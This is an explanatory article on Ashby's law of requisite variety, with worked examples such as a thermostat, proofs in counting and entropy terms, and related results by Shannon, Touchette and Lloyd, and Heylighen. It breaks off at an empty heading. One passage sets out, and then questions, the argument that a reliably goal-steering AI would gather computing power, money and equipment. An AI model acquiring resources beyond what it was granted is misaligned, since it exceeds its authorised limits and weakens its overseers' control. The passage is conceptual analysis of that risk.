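# Ashby's law of requisite variety and whether robust regulation demands growing capacity

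## Regulators, disturbances and the meanings of capacity

A regulator can hold an outcome steady against many different disturbances only if it has enough different responses to them. This is Ashby's law of requisite variety, a theorem of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set it out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), and later writers have applied it to companies, ageing bodies and AI systems. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, calls it a very simple theorem of information theory with "truly profound consequences". People rarely dispute the theorem itself, but they do dispute one supposed consequence, that any system that stays on target across varied conditions must keep gaining capacity and resources.

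### A heated room

The occupants of a room with an electric heater and a thermostat want the air to stay between 19 and 21 °C. The air temperature is the essential variable, a quantity that must stay within limits. The range from 19 to 21 °C is the acceptable set, the outcomes that count as success. A disturbance is any event that would push the temperature out of that range if nothing responded, such as a frost, an open window or a dozen guests. The regulator is the part that acts to keep outcomes acceptable despite disturbances, here the thermostat and the heater it switches. Ashby's own example was a laboratory water-bath, held between 36 and 37 °C despite draughts, added cold water and cold objects dipped into it.

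Ashby judged a regulator by how little can be learned about the disturbances from the essential variable. Someone in a well-regulated room with the blinds drawn cannot tell from the temperature what the weather is like. No thermostat passes this test perfectly, because it detects a frost only when the room gets colder. Ashby called such a device error-controlled. Small errors have to occur, because the device uses the information in them to prevent large ones.

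Variety is the number of distinguishable states or actions in a set, and this number depends on the observer. A semaphore with two arms, each with eight positions, has 64 combinations close up, but a distant observer who cannot tell the arms apart sees only 36. For the room, suppose that eight bands of outdoor temperature are worth distinguishing and that the window is either open or shut, which makes 8 × 2 = 16 possible disturbances.

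It is often easier to give variety in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the count. Sixteen disturbances are 4 bits, since 2⁴ = 16, and the 4 bits are simply 3 for the weather plus 1 for the window, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Now suppose that nobody ever opens the window in the four coldest bands. Those bands contribute four combinations and the milder ones eight, so only 12 disturbances really occur. To convert 12 into bits on a pocket calculator, multiply its ordinary base-10 logarithm by 3.322:

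log₂ 12 = 3.322 × log₁₀ 12 = 3.322 × 1.079 ≈ 3.6 bits.

The habit of shutting the window in cold weather is a constraint, meaning a regularity among disturbances that makes their actual variety smaller than it appears.

Regulation is also easier if the occupants tolerate anything from 17 to 23 °C, because the same response then works for more kinds of weather. Thick walls help too, by absorbing a short cold spell before the thermostat has to act. Absorbing a disturbance this way, without choosing a response, is called buffering.

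### Ashby and the problem of survival

Ashby (1903–1972) came to regulation through medicine. In 1928, as a student at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, he began a journal on the theory of organisation as applied to the nervous system, which the University of Illinois Archives describe as a relaxation from his everyday work. From 1930 to 1959 he worked as a clinical psychiatrist and research pathologist. By 1936, according to the British Library (2016), he had conceived of a machine that would replicate the adaptive behaviour of the brain, and in March 1948 he successfully tested one, the homeostat, an electromechanical device that returned to equilibrium after a disturbance. When the book appeared he was director of research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester. According to its preface, the purpose of the whole book is to find the principles to follow in restoring a sick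 organism to normal function.

In the book, Ashby also used the law to help explain how organisms survive. He gave survival an exact meaning by taking all the states a mouse could be in and marking off those we would call a living mouse. The mouse survives a cat's attack if its new state is still one of these, with essential variables such as temperature and blood volume within their limits. Ashby argued that over two billion years, the genes that lasted were those that put some defence between these variables and the dangers of the world. The tortoise's defence is a shell, which acts as a buffer, while ours is a brain. The brain's defence resembles that of a fencer without armour, who must watch the opponent and meet each thrust with a suitable parry. The law applies to this second kind of defence, because the fencer needs as many different parries as the thrusts call for.

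### Four things called capacity

A regulator that fails lacks capacity of some kind, and much of the disagreement about the law comes from confusing four kinds of it. For example, the thermostat might have a sensor that checks the air once a minute and registers only whether it is below 20 °C, and the heater might have a power of 10 kilowatts.

| Meaning of "capacity" | Unit | In the heated room |
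|---|---|---|
| Repertoire: the set of different responses | a count, or bits | two settings, on and off: 1 bit |
| Channel capacity: the most information per unit of time that can pass from disturbance to response | bits per minute | one yes-or-no reading a minute: 1 bit per minute |
| Size of the internal model: the internal states that correspond to states of the thing regulated | bits | a switch with one position for "too cold" and one for "warm enough": 1 bit |
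| Physical means: energy, force, stocks and equipment | kilowatts, fuel, machinery | 10 kilowatts and a supply of current |

The owner can enlarge the repertoire without adding heating power. Wiring the same heating element in five equal sections gives the thermostat six settings, from 0 to 10 kilowatts in steps of 2, or about 2.6 bits.

The two-setting thermostat is less limited than it looks against twelve kinds of disturbance. Over an hour it makes sixty choices between on and off, which allows 2⁶⁰ different patterns, and a heater that runs for fifteen minutes of that hour gives out a quarter of its full heat. The walls and air smooth out the switching. The size of a repertoire therefore means little unless we specify the period over which we count responses, which is a reason to think in terms of channel capacity. Ashby himself restated the law this way, saying that a regulator's capacity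 as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

One of Ashby's exercises shows that a small channel can be enough for regulation. A ship's telegraph can signal one of nine speeds to the engine room at most once every five seconds, and the wheel can set one of fifty rudder positions each second. The telegraph therefore carries log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits every five seconds, or about 0.6 bits per second, and the wheel carries log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits per second. The total is about 6.3 bits per second, whatever the ship's tonnage or engine power. Experience shows that this control is normally enough to keep ships safe, so the disturbances that threaten them, such as gusts, traffic and shoals, normally present no more than about 6.3 bits of variety per second.

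The internal model matters because responses are useless unless they match the disturbance. A device that tossed a coin every minute to decide whether to heat would have the thermostat's two settings and 10 kilowatts, but it would regulate nothing. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) calls what this device lacks requisite knowledge, and gives an extended form of the law with separate terms for the variety of disturbances, the variety of actions, the lack of knowledge about which action fits, and buffering. Variety of actions and buffering improve regulation, while lack of knowledge worsens it. The coin-tosser has 1 bit of action variety and 1 bit of ignorance, which cancel. A controller that stores how fast the room cools at each outdoor temperature, and receives the forecast, can start heating before the frost arrives. Its model is far larger than the thermostat's, but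 its repertoire and heater are the same.

Ashby deliberately left out one meaning of capacity, physical means. Biologists used to ask, he wrote, where a rabbit's egg gets the energy to grow. Cyberneticists take the energy for granted and ask why the egg turns into a rabbit rather than a dog or a fish. He defined the field as the study of systems "open to energy but closed to information and control". He also described a crane worked by compressed air, in which a force of 1 pound at a lever may produce a force of 1,000 pounds at the hook. The extra work comes from the air supply, and the lever only directs it. In the same way, one bit from the thermostat's sensor directs 10,000 watts.

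Enough variety is necessary for regulation but not sufficient, and a heater's power also matters. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper on what it means to control an AI system, illustrates the law with a heating system too weak to warm a room during a blizzard, which it describes as lacking requisite variety. This is a natural way to talk, but it conflates power with variety. Replacing a 2-kilowatt heater with a 10-kilowatt one changes the effect of switching it on, but the switch still has two positions, so the variety of responses, as Ashby counted it, stays the same. With the weak heater, neither "on" nor "off" brings the room to 19 °C in a blizzard, and the number of settings does not show this.

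*An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) calls it a key limitation that Ashby's law does not account for the scale of a response, and proposes a version in which larger changes in the environment require larger responses. On that account, a regulator capable of a large response can manage with a coarse description of its surroundings, as a thermostat does.

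The blizzard paper distinguishes intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do. If the installer has locked a powerful heater so that it never runs at full power, whether the room stays warm depends on the restricted range.

### Large enough, and growing

In each of these senses, a regulator can have enough capacity without its capacity growing. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) gives the example of a robot that handles four types of screw. If it must also handle two new types, it needs enough variety for six situations, an increase from 2 to about 2.6 bits. It then needs no more variety until a seventh type is added.

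If next winter brings the same twelve kinds of disturbance as this one, a thermostat that coped this year will cope again. For it to need ever more capacity, the disturbances would have to keep becoming more varied, or the occupants would have to keep narrowing the range of temperatures they accept, for example from 19–21 °C this year to 19.9–20.1 °C the next. Either can happen, but Ashby's law doesn't imply that it will.

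There are remedies other than growth for a regulator that is too small. Ashby listed three possibilities for an organism with limited resources in a large and complex environment. It can lower its standards, which he thought a somewhat trivial solution. It can increase the scope and power of its regulator. Or the disturbances may prove to contain a constraint, so that the regulator has less variety to meet than it seemed. Ashby chose to study this last case in detail.

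The question is whether staying on target across varied conditions implies gaining capacity and resources, or only having a rich enough internal structure. There are three main answers. On the growth view, the law pushes regulators to keep enlarging their capacity. On the knowledge view, it constrains only the information or internal model that a regulator needs. On the fixed-requirement view, it sets a finite minimum, which a regulator of constant size can meet. On the growth view, we would expect the room to have more sensors, a bigger heater and perhaps its own fuel store after thirty years. On the knowledge view, we would expect a cleverer controller, while the fixed-requirement view allows for the same thermostat.

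The choice also matters for an argument about AI. According to this argument, an AI system that reliably steers outcomes to a target under all sorts of conditions must have the capacity to counter the disturbances it meets, and so it will gather computing power, money and equipment, whatever its inner nature. The argument is appealing because one could predict the gathering from reliability alone, without settling whether the system has desires or what its training made it want. If the argument is sound, developers could not get a dependable system that gathers few resources by shaping its motives, because dependability itself would lead to the gathering. If it fails, a dependable system might run indefinitely on fixed resources, and one would again need to examine its motives to predict whether it would gather more.

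Ashby's law implies that robust regulation demands growing capacity only when combined with three further claims: that more responses require more energy and material, that the need for them keeps rising, and that a system short of capacity will act to get more. A thermostat does not support the third claim. In a blizzard, its switch may stay on all night while the room gets cold, but it does nothing to increase the heater's capacity.

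## What Ashby's law says and how it is proved

Ashby proved his law using a game in which two players, D and R, can both see a table of letters. D moves first by choosing a row. R, knowing D's choice, then chooses a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is an *a*.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

With this table R can win every round by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. R could also force a *b* every time, or a *c*, because every row contains all three letters. If R loses column γ, D can win by choosing row 3, where only *c* and *b* are left. R must also see D's move. If R had to choose a column first, all three letters would remain possible whichever column R took.

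D stands for the disturbance, R for the regulator, and the table for the part of the world that turns a disturbance and a response into a result. In the heated room, the rows would be kinds of weather, the columns would be heater settings, and the letters would be room temperatures.

### Nine disturbances and three responses

To find a general limit, Ashby used a larger table, with nine rows for D and three columns for R. With its columns in a different order, it reads:

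| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | f | f |
| 2 | f | k | e |
| 3 | a | m | k |
| 4 | b | b | b |
| 5 | c | c | q |
| 6 | m | h | h |
| 7 | d | j | d |
| 8 | j | a | p |
| 9 | h | l | n |

Letters recur across columns, but no column contains the same letter twice. R must choose one column for each row. Suppose R has no particular target and only tries to keep the number of different letters as low as possible as D goes through all nine rows. R cannot end up with fewer than three letters, and the proof takes five steps.

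1. Pick any letter, such as *k*, and suppose that R's choices produce it in four different rows.
2. R has only three columns, so R must have used the same column in at least two of those four rows.
3. That column would then contain *k* twice, and no column contains a letter twice.
4. So R can get the same letter in at most three rows.
5. Nine rows, with at most three rows to a letter, need at least 9/3 = 3 letters.

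The same argument works for any table in which no column contains the same outcome twice. If the table has *r* rows and *c* columns, at least *r*/*c* different outcomes remain, rounded up. In the table above, a player who always chooses the same column gets nine different outcomes, one who uses two columns gets at least five (9/2 = 4.5, rounded up), and one who uses all three gets at least three.

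Ashby proved it by going down the table row by row. R can get *k* in the first three rows by choosing α, then β, then γ. By the fourth row R has used every column once, so it must reuse one and get a new letter.

The law rules out fewer than three outcomes, but R cannot get down to three here. Row 4 contains only *b*, row 5 contains only *c* and *q*, and none of these letters appears in any other row, so these two rows need a letter each. The other seven rows need at least three more, for example *k* for rows 1 to 3, *h* for rows 6 and 9, and *j* for rows 7 and 8. The best R can do is therefore five. Whether R can reach the minimum set by the law depends on how the letters are arranged in the table.

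### The condition that no column repeats an outcome

The proof depends on the condition that no column contains the same letter twice. This means that if the regulator keeps to one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Ashby gives the example of a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in exposure and distance. To bring all the negatives to a uniform density and sharpness, the camera must have at least twenty settings. A photographer who accepts a little blur can use one setting for several distances, and so needs fewer than twenty.

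When outcomes repeat in a column, a regulator can succeed with very little variety. Another of Ashby's tables has five rows, and its third column is *a, a, a, a, b*. If D never plays the fifth row, R can always win by choosing that column without seeing D's move, so one response handles four disturbances. Ashby set such tables aside because they make R's game too easy to be interesting, and later covered them with a more general formula.

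Whether a column has repeats depends partly on how finely we describe the outcomes. With the heater on a given setting, frosts of −3 °C and −4 °C lead to slightly different room temperatures, which a good enough thermometer will distinguish. If we record only whether the occupants are comfortable, the two frosts may give the same result. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler is waiting for one of three possible guests. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler needs only gin and sherry to please whichever guest comes, because gin suits Mrs B and sherry suits either man. The outcome "guest content" therefore appears twice in the sherry column.

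People often quote the law without this condition, saying that a controller must have at least as much variety as the disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that this version does not hold in general. Its example is a bacterium that can only raise or lower its rate of random movement, yet copes with many kinds of danger and opportunity because its random moves are normally enough to take it somewhere favourable. The example somewhat exaggerates the difference in variety, since a bacterium chooses between its two actions many times an hour, much as a thermostat does. But a single response can clearly bring many different starting positions to the same good end, which the unqualified version does not allow for.

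### The law in bits, with buffering

In bits, the division *r*/*c* becomes a subtraction. If V<sub>D</sub>, V<sub>R</sub> and V<sub>O</sub> are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, each as a base-2 logarithm, then

V<sub>O</sub> ≥ V<sub>D</sub> − V<sub>R</sub>.

For the table of nine rows, V<sub>D</sub> = log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits and V<sub>R</sub> = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The outcomes must therefore keep at least 1.58 bits of variety, which is three outcomes again. If the disturbances stay the same, only raising V<sub>R</sub> can lower this minimum, which Ashby summarized as "variety can destroy variety".

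The more general formula allows for repeats. Suppose that each outcome appears up to *k* times in a column, so that a single response can bring as many as *k* different disturbances to the same result. R can then get one outcome in up to *k* × *c* rows, and at least *r*/(*k* × *c*) outcomes remain. In bits,

V<sub>O</sub> ≥ V<sub>D</sub> − V<sub>R</sub> − log₂ *k*.

The last term accounts for buffering. If the room's walls are so thick that three neighbouring kinds of weather always produce the same indoor temperature, then *k* = 3. With nine kinds of weather and three heater settings, the regulator could then at best hold the room at a single temperature, since 9/(3 × 3) = 1.

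### The same law with probabilities

Counting treats a storm that comes once in ten years in the same way as a daily breeze. Entropy, the measure of uncertainty from information theory, takes account of how often things happen. For disturbances with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H(D) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

When all the disturbances are equally likely, this equals the logarithm of their number, so nine give 3.17 bits, as before. When some are rare, it is smaller. If a storm comes on one day in a hundred, the uncertainty about whether it will come today is only 0.08 bits.

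The proof uses these quantities:

- H(D), H(R) and H(E) are our uncertainty about the disturbance, the response and the outcome. The E stands for the essential variable.
- H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once we know the disturbance. H(D|R) and H(E|R) are the uncertainty about the disturbance and about the outcome that remains once we know the response.
- H(D,R) is the uncertainty about the disturbance and the response taken together, and H(R,E) is the same for the response and the outcome.
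- K is the number of bits that buffering can remove from the outcome while the response stays fixed.

The no-repeat condition, with an allowance for buffering, now becomes

H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) − K.

Once we know the response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, except where buffering merges them. The outcome is therefore at least as uncertain as the disturbance, less K. The rest is algebra that holds for any three quantities, whatever causes what:

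1. H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R), because both sides equal H(D,R).
2. By the no-repeat condition, H(D|R) is at most H(E|R) + K. Hence H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) + K.
3. H(R) + H(E|R) equals H(R,E), and the uncertainty about two things together is never more than the sum of the two uncertainties, so it is at most H(R) + H(E).
4. Therefore H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E) + K, and so H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) + H(R|D) − K.

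The web edition of Ashby's book prints H<sub>D</sub>(E) in the last line, where his derivation gives H<sub>D</sub>(R), his notation for H(R|D). The edition also prints "log V<sub>R</sub>" in the formula with buffering, although V<sub>R</sub> is already a logarithm.

The two middle terms have a simple meaning. H(R) measures how much the regulator's behaviour varies, and H(R|D) measures how much of that variation has nothing to do with the disturbance. Their difference, H(R) − H(R|D), is the mutual information between disturbance and response, written I(D;R). Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015), in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*, describe it as the information the regulator can use to reach its goal. The law becomes

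H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R) − K.

### Only matched responses count

In this form, a response helps only to the extent that it depends on the disturbance. Suppose a room faces sixteen equally likely kinds of weather, or 4 bits, and has a heater with sixteen settings, but the sensor can only tell the warmer eight kinds from the colder eight. The controller picks at random among eight settings for the warmer half and among the other eight for the colder half. It uses all sixteen equally often, so H(R) = 4 bits. But 3 of these bits are random, so I(D;R) = 1 bit, and the room temperature keeps at least 3 bits of variety unless buffering removes some. A heater with two settings, one for each half, would give the same lower bound.

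In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers report to the general, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. The general therefore receives at most 10 × 60 × 480 × 2 = 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the ten million that complete regulation would take. Better intelligence would not solve the problem, because the general can dictate only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. Complete regulation here means countering every manoeuvre that an observer could tell apart, and a general who only has to hold one bridge can ignore most of them.

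A regulator's response can depend on the disturbance only if something in the regulator registers which disturbance has occurred. Those who read the law as a limit on knowledge start from this requirement.

### How many responses a regulator needs

Suppose that the acceptable set contains *A* different outcomes. A regulator with *c* responses can bring at most *k* × *c* disturbances to any one outcome, so it can bring at most *k* × *c* × *A* disturbances into the acceptable set. If it must deal with all *r* disturbances, *c* must be at least *r*/(*k* × *A*). In bits,

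response bits ≥ disturbance bits − buffering bits − tolerance bits,

where the tolerance bits are log₂ *A*.

Suppose a system faces 1,024 possible disturbances, or 10 bits of variety. If buffering lets each response bring up to four disturbances to the same outcome, the regulator needs 2 fewer bits. If eight outcomes are acceptable, it needs 3 fewer. The regulator therefore needs at least 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 bits, or 32 responses. With 32 responses, it can bring up to 4 × 32 = 128 disturbances to each outcome, so the eight outcomes together can account for all 1,024.

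Doubling the number of disturbances to 2,048 adds one bit, so the regulator then needs 6 bits, or 64 responses. Each new yes-or-no disturbance that is independent of the others, such as whether someone has left a window open, doubles the number of combinations. The regulator then needs twice as many responses, but it doesn't necessarily need twice as many parts. Adding one two-way switch to a set of five raises the number of possible combinations of positions from 32 to 64. Enlarging the acceptable set from eight outcomes to sixteen would bring the requirement back down to 32 responses.

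When buffering and tolerance together add up to as many bits as the disturbances, the regulator needs no variety under the formula, as with the tortoise in its shell.

Anyone using the formula should count tolerance only once. If we list every comfortable temperature as a separate outcome, the width of the comfortable range belongs in the tolerance bits. If we group these temperatures as one outcome, "comfortable", the width has already raised *k*, and subtracting it again would make the regulator's task look easier than it is. We must also decide whether to count disturbances or weight them by probability. If most of the 1,024 disturbances are rare, H(D) is well below 10 bits, and on average less information has to pass from disturbance to response. But a regulator that must never fail still needs 32 responses, including some it will hardly ever use.

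The formula assumes that the target stays the same. Ashby also considered a controller, C, who tells the regulator which outcome to aim for and can change that target at any time. In one of his exercises, C sends targets at 20 bits per second. A source of noise produces disturbances at 5 bits per second, but if the regulator did nothing, the outcome would vary by only 2 bits per second, because the world absorbs the rest. The regulator then needs at least 2 bits per second of information about the disturbances and 20 about its orders, and its actions must carry 22. Following a changing target can therefore require far more capacity than resisting disturbances. "Control" in this sense depends on regulation, since C can be sure of getting the outcome it orders only if the regulator can already cancel the disturbances.

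### Shannon's correction channel

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had published a closely related result in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Ashby wrote in *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958) that he had found his own law before noticing its connection to a theorem from "a world far removed from the biological".

Shannon's Theorem 10 concerns a noisy line and an observer who can see both the message sent and the message received. The observer sends corrections to the receiver along a second line, the correction channel. If the capacity of this channel equals the uncertainty about the original message that remains once the receiver has the garbled one, suitable coding lets the observer correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors. This is impossible with less capacity.

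Suppose that a line carries 1,000 binary digits per second and noise reverses one in a hundred at random. Correcting the roughly ten errors each second takes 81 bits, rather than one bit per error, because the corrections have to specify which digits are wrong.

Ashby matched his law to Shannon's theorem term by term. The disturbance corresponds to Shannon's noise, and the regulator to the correction channel. Shannon's message corresponds to a message of zero entropy, since the regulator has to "transmit" constancy to the essential variable. The proofs are also similar. Shannon showed that the uncertainty left after correction is at least the uncertainty caused by the noise minus the entropy of the correction signal, which has the same form as H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

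Principia Cybernetica Web's entry *Tenth Theorem of Information Theory* calls Shannon's theorem an "isomorph" of Ashby's law, but the two match fully only in the half of Shannon's theorem that sets a limit on what is possible. Shannon also proved that a correction channel of the required capacity is enough, whereas Ashby's law does not guarantee that a regulator with the required variety will succeed. A receiver who knows that a digit is wrong can always correct it by reversing it, just as R always has a winning column in the three-by-three game. But a doctor may know exactly which poison a patient has swallowed and have no antidote. Shannon's guarantee also relies on coding the corrections over long stretches of message, and a regulator often has to act sooner.

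### What experiments can and cannot decide

Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment". He compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot. The law is a statement about possible arrangements in a rectangular table, so no new device, circuit or chemical element could overturn it.

To apply the law to a real situation, we have to fill in the table by observation, finding out how many disturbances there are, how often a single response leads to the same outcome and which outcomes are acceptable. Ashby went further than the theorem allows when he discussed how far a dictator can control a country. People commonly said that Hitler's control over Germany was total, but Ashby wrote that according to the law it amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He added that this would have to be tested in the future. The figure follows only if each of the dictator's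 orders deals with no more than one disturbance. But when thousands of officials carry out a standing order, that single response may bring many different situations to the same result. For the dictator, the officials are part of the table and make *k* very large. This depends on the officials' own variety, so although the figure of one man is wrong in that case, Ashby's point still holds for the government as a whole.

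Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, argued that the law is a "limited tautology" rather than a generally applicable one. On this view, people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may overlook good controller designs. Ashby would have accepted "tautology" in the sense that the law follows from its assumptions alone. "Limited" is the more important word, because the simple version covers only situations where outcomes don't repeat, and the version with buffering covers the others only if we know how much buffering there is. An engineer who assumes there is no buffering (K = 0) may build a controller with hundreds of settings where thicker insulation would have been enough.

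### Touchette and Lloyd's inequality for control

Each round of Ashby's game is separate, but many real systems carry their state over from one moment to the next, and some make their own deviations worse. Touchette and Lloyd derived an inequality for such systems in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) and treated it more fully in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). In their model, a system starts in an uncertain state X, a controller in state C acts on it, and the system ends in state X′. In open-loop control the action does not depend on the system's state, just as a hand brake works the same way whatever the car is doing. In closed-loop control the controller measures the system before acting.

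Write ΔH<sub>open</sub> for the largest reduction in entropy that any single action can achieve without a measurement. Then

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH<sub>open</sub> + I(X;C).

Each bit of information the controller gathers lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than blind action could. Equivalently, H(X′) ≥ H(X) − I(X;C) − ΔH<sub>open</sub>, which is Ashby's inequality with the initial state as the disturbance, the final state as the outcome and ΔH<sub>open</sub> in place of K. The proof is also similar. After the measurement, the controller's remaining uncertainty about the system is H(X) − I(X;C) on average, and no action can reduce it by more than ΔH<sub>open</sub>.

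Touchette and Lloyd's simplest case is a system that is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The goal is to put it in state 0, and the controller can either leave it alone or switch it. Without a measurement, both states remain equally likely whichever action the controller takes, so ΔH<sub>open</sub> = 0. With a perfect sensor, the controller switches the system only when it is in state 1, and the uncertainty falls to zero.

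Now suppose the sensor is wrong one time in ten. The entropy of a one-in-ten error is 0.47 bits, so the sensor provides I(X;C) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information. Whenever the reading is wrong, the controller's action leaves the system in state 1, so the final uncertainty is 0.47 bits, the minimum the inequality allows. If the controller had a third action that set the system to 0 whatever its state, it would need no sensor. In Touchette and Lloyd's terms, the controller needs information here because its two actions only rearrange the possible states and never merge them.

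The inequality sets a minimum rate of measurement when a system amplifies its own deviations. Suppose we know a system's position only to within an interval that doubles in width at every step. To stop the uncertainty from growing, a controller has to gather at least 1 bit per step. A sensor can provide that bit by reporting which half of the interval the system is in. That half stretches back to full width during the next step, and the controller shifts it over the target. More generally, if the interval grows by a factor of 2<sup>λ</sup> per step, the controller needs at least λ bits per step. Touchette and Lloyd also simulated the logistic map, a chaotic equation, with a controller that ran from step 50 to step 150. The controller held the system near its target, and the erratic movement resumed as soon as the controller was switched off.

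### A steady outcome can be a bad one

These inequalities all limit how much the outcome varies, but an outcome can be steady without being good. Touchette and Lloyd note that controlling a system "requires more than limiting its entropy", although the ability to limit entropy is a prerequisite. In their two-state example, the target is state 0. If the sensor is always wrong, the controller leaves the system alone when it is in state 1 and switches it when it is in state 0. The system always ends in state 1, so its final entropy is zero. By their measure of efficiency, this controller is as good as one with a perfect sensor, even though it always misses the target. Girolami and colleagues make the same objection to entropy as a measure of control, and suggest judging regulation by a cost function suited to the task.

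The acceptable set enters the requirement formula only through its size, so any eight acceptable outcomes count as 3 bits. A regulator with 32 responses might satisfy the formula and still hold a room within eight temperatures that are all below freezing. To find out whether it can hold the room between 19 and 21 °C, we have to check in the table whether every kind of weather has a heater setting that gives one of those temperatures.

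## The view that the law pushes systems to grow

For a fixed set of disturbances, Ashby's law sets the minimum capacity a regulator needs, and one that has reached it can stay there. Supporters of the growth view think few real regulators can stay at the minimum, because surplus capacity is useful and the minimum keeps rising. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, of the Free University of Brussels, made the fullest argument for this view in *The Growth of Structural and Functional Complexity during Evolution* (1996), which uses the law to explain why life has become more complex.

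### Useful information and unlimited disturbances

One of Ashby's own remarks points towards growth. Although organisms survive by keeping variety away from their essential variables, he noticed that the higher organisms have sensitive skins, responsive nervous systems and often an instinct, in play or curiosity, to bring in more variety than they immediately need. He explained that variety reaches an organism in two forms. Some threatens it directly, and the organism has to block it. The rest passes through the regulator, which can use it to block the threats, as when a fencer sees a thrust coming. Ashby wrote that this useful information "should (if the regulator can be provided) be made as large as possible".

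The inequality H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R) − K limits how much growth in a regulator's information capacity is useful, because the information that responses carry about disturbances, I(D;R), cannot exceed H(D), the uncertainty about the disturbances. If a room is exposed to sixteen equally likely kinds of weather, a sensor can supply at most 4 useful bits. One of Ashby's exercises describes an insect whose optic nerve has a hundred fibres, each able to carry 20 bits per second. The insect faces ten independent dangers, each either present or absent in any second. The nerve can carry 2,000 bits per second, but the dangers supply at most 10, so a larger nerve would not make the insect any safer from them.

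The growth view therefore depends on the variety of disturbances being unlimited. Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn stated this premise on Principia Cybernetica Web, writing that "the variety of perturbations a system can potentially be confronted with is unlimited". They concluded that we should always try to maximise a system's internal variety, so that it is ready for any contingency, foreseeable or not.

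An infinite list of possible disturbances does not by itself require an infinite number of responses. Suppose the most common disturbance makes up half of all cases, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. The entropy of this distribution is only 2 bits. If each disturbance needs its own response, ten responses can handle all but 1 case in 1,024, and twenty can handle all but about one in a million. A thirtieth response would add almost nothing, unless a single failure is fatal.

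The advice makes more sense if the frequency of disturbances declines slowly from the most common to the rarest. Suppose that the most common disturbance makes up 1/2 of cases, the next 1/6, the next 1/12, and the *n*th 1/(*n* × (*n* + 1)). Then ten responses leave 1 case in 11 uncovered, a hundred leave 1 in 101, and a thousand leave 1 in 1,001. The regulator roughly halves its failures each time it doubles its repertoire, however large the repertoire already is. We can find out only by observation which of these patterns a given environment resembles.

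### Heylighen's argument in five premises

Heylighen gave his argument briefly in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Growth of Complexity* and at length in the 1996 paper. It has five premises:

1. Greater control raises fitness, because an organism that can counter more kinds of disturbance survives in more kinds of circumstances. This is an empirical claim.
2. Greater control needs a greater variety of responses. This is Ashby's theorem, provided that buffering and the acceptable set stay the same.
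3. The environment as a whole always has more variety than the system, so there is always more control to gain. This is an empirical assumption.
4. More responses also make it harder to choose the right one, so the gains stop at a trade-off point, which is higher where the surroundings are more varied. This is an empirical claim.
5. The surroundings include rivals that are gaining variety too, and each rival's gains move the other's trade-off point upward. This is also an empirical claim.

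Heylighen concluded that systems in direct interaction with each other will tend to grow more complex, and at an increasing speed.

In this view, only the claim that control needs variety comes from Ashby. Heylighen also stated that claim in its unqualified form, which leaves out buffering. Through buffering, natural selection can improve an animal's protection without adding new responses, for example by giving it a thicker shell.

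Ashby wrote that a better regulator gives an organism a better chance of survival, other things being equal. Heylighen made the comparison more exact. A system that can survive situations A, B and C is fitter in an absolute sense than one that can survive only A and B. A system that survives A, B and C can't be ranked this way against one that survives C, D and E, although both rank below one that survives all five. Evolution could therefore increase control in countless directions, and Heylighen did not expect it to follow a fixed course towards human beings. But he too needed the phrase "other things being equal", since the ability to survive C may use up food or time that the organism needs in A and B.

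One disadvantage of greater variety, in Heylighen's account of the trade-off point, is that it makes decisions harder. An animal with 100 available actions that needs a sequence of ten has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, sequences to choose from. It can cope by dividing the problem into parts, as a predator does when it locates, stalks, chases and kills its prey. If a hunt divides into five independent stages of two actions each, and only 20 actions are relevant to each stage, there are 20² = 400 pairs to compare per stage, or 2,000 in all. Heylighen thought that such divisions lead to a hierarchy of control, with goals such as "reduce hunger" at the top and leg movements at the bottom. The hierarchy makes large repertoires manageable, but each added action still makes decisions harder. He accepted that in a stable environment a system's variety would level off at its trade-off point, very low for viruses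 and very high for human beings.

### Rivals that raise each other's requirements

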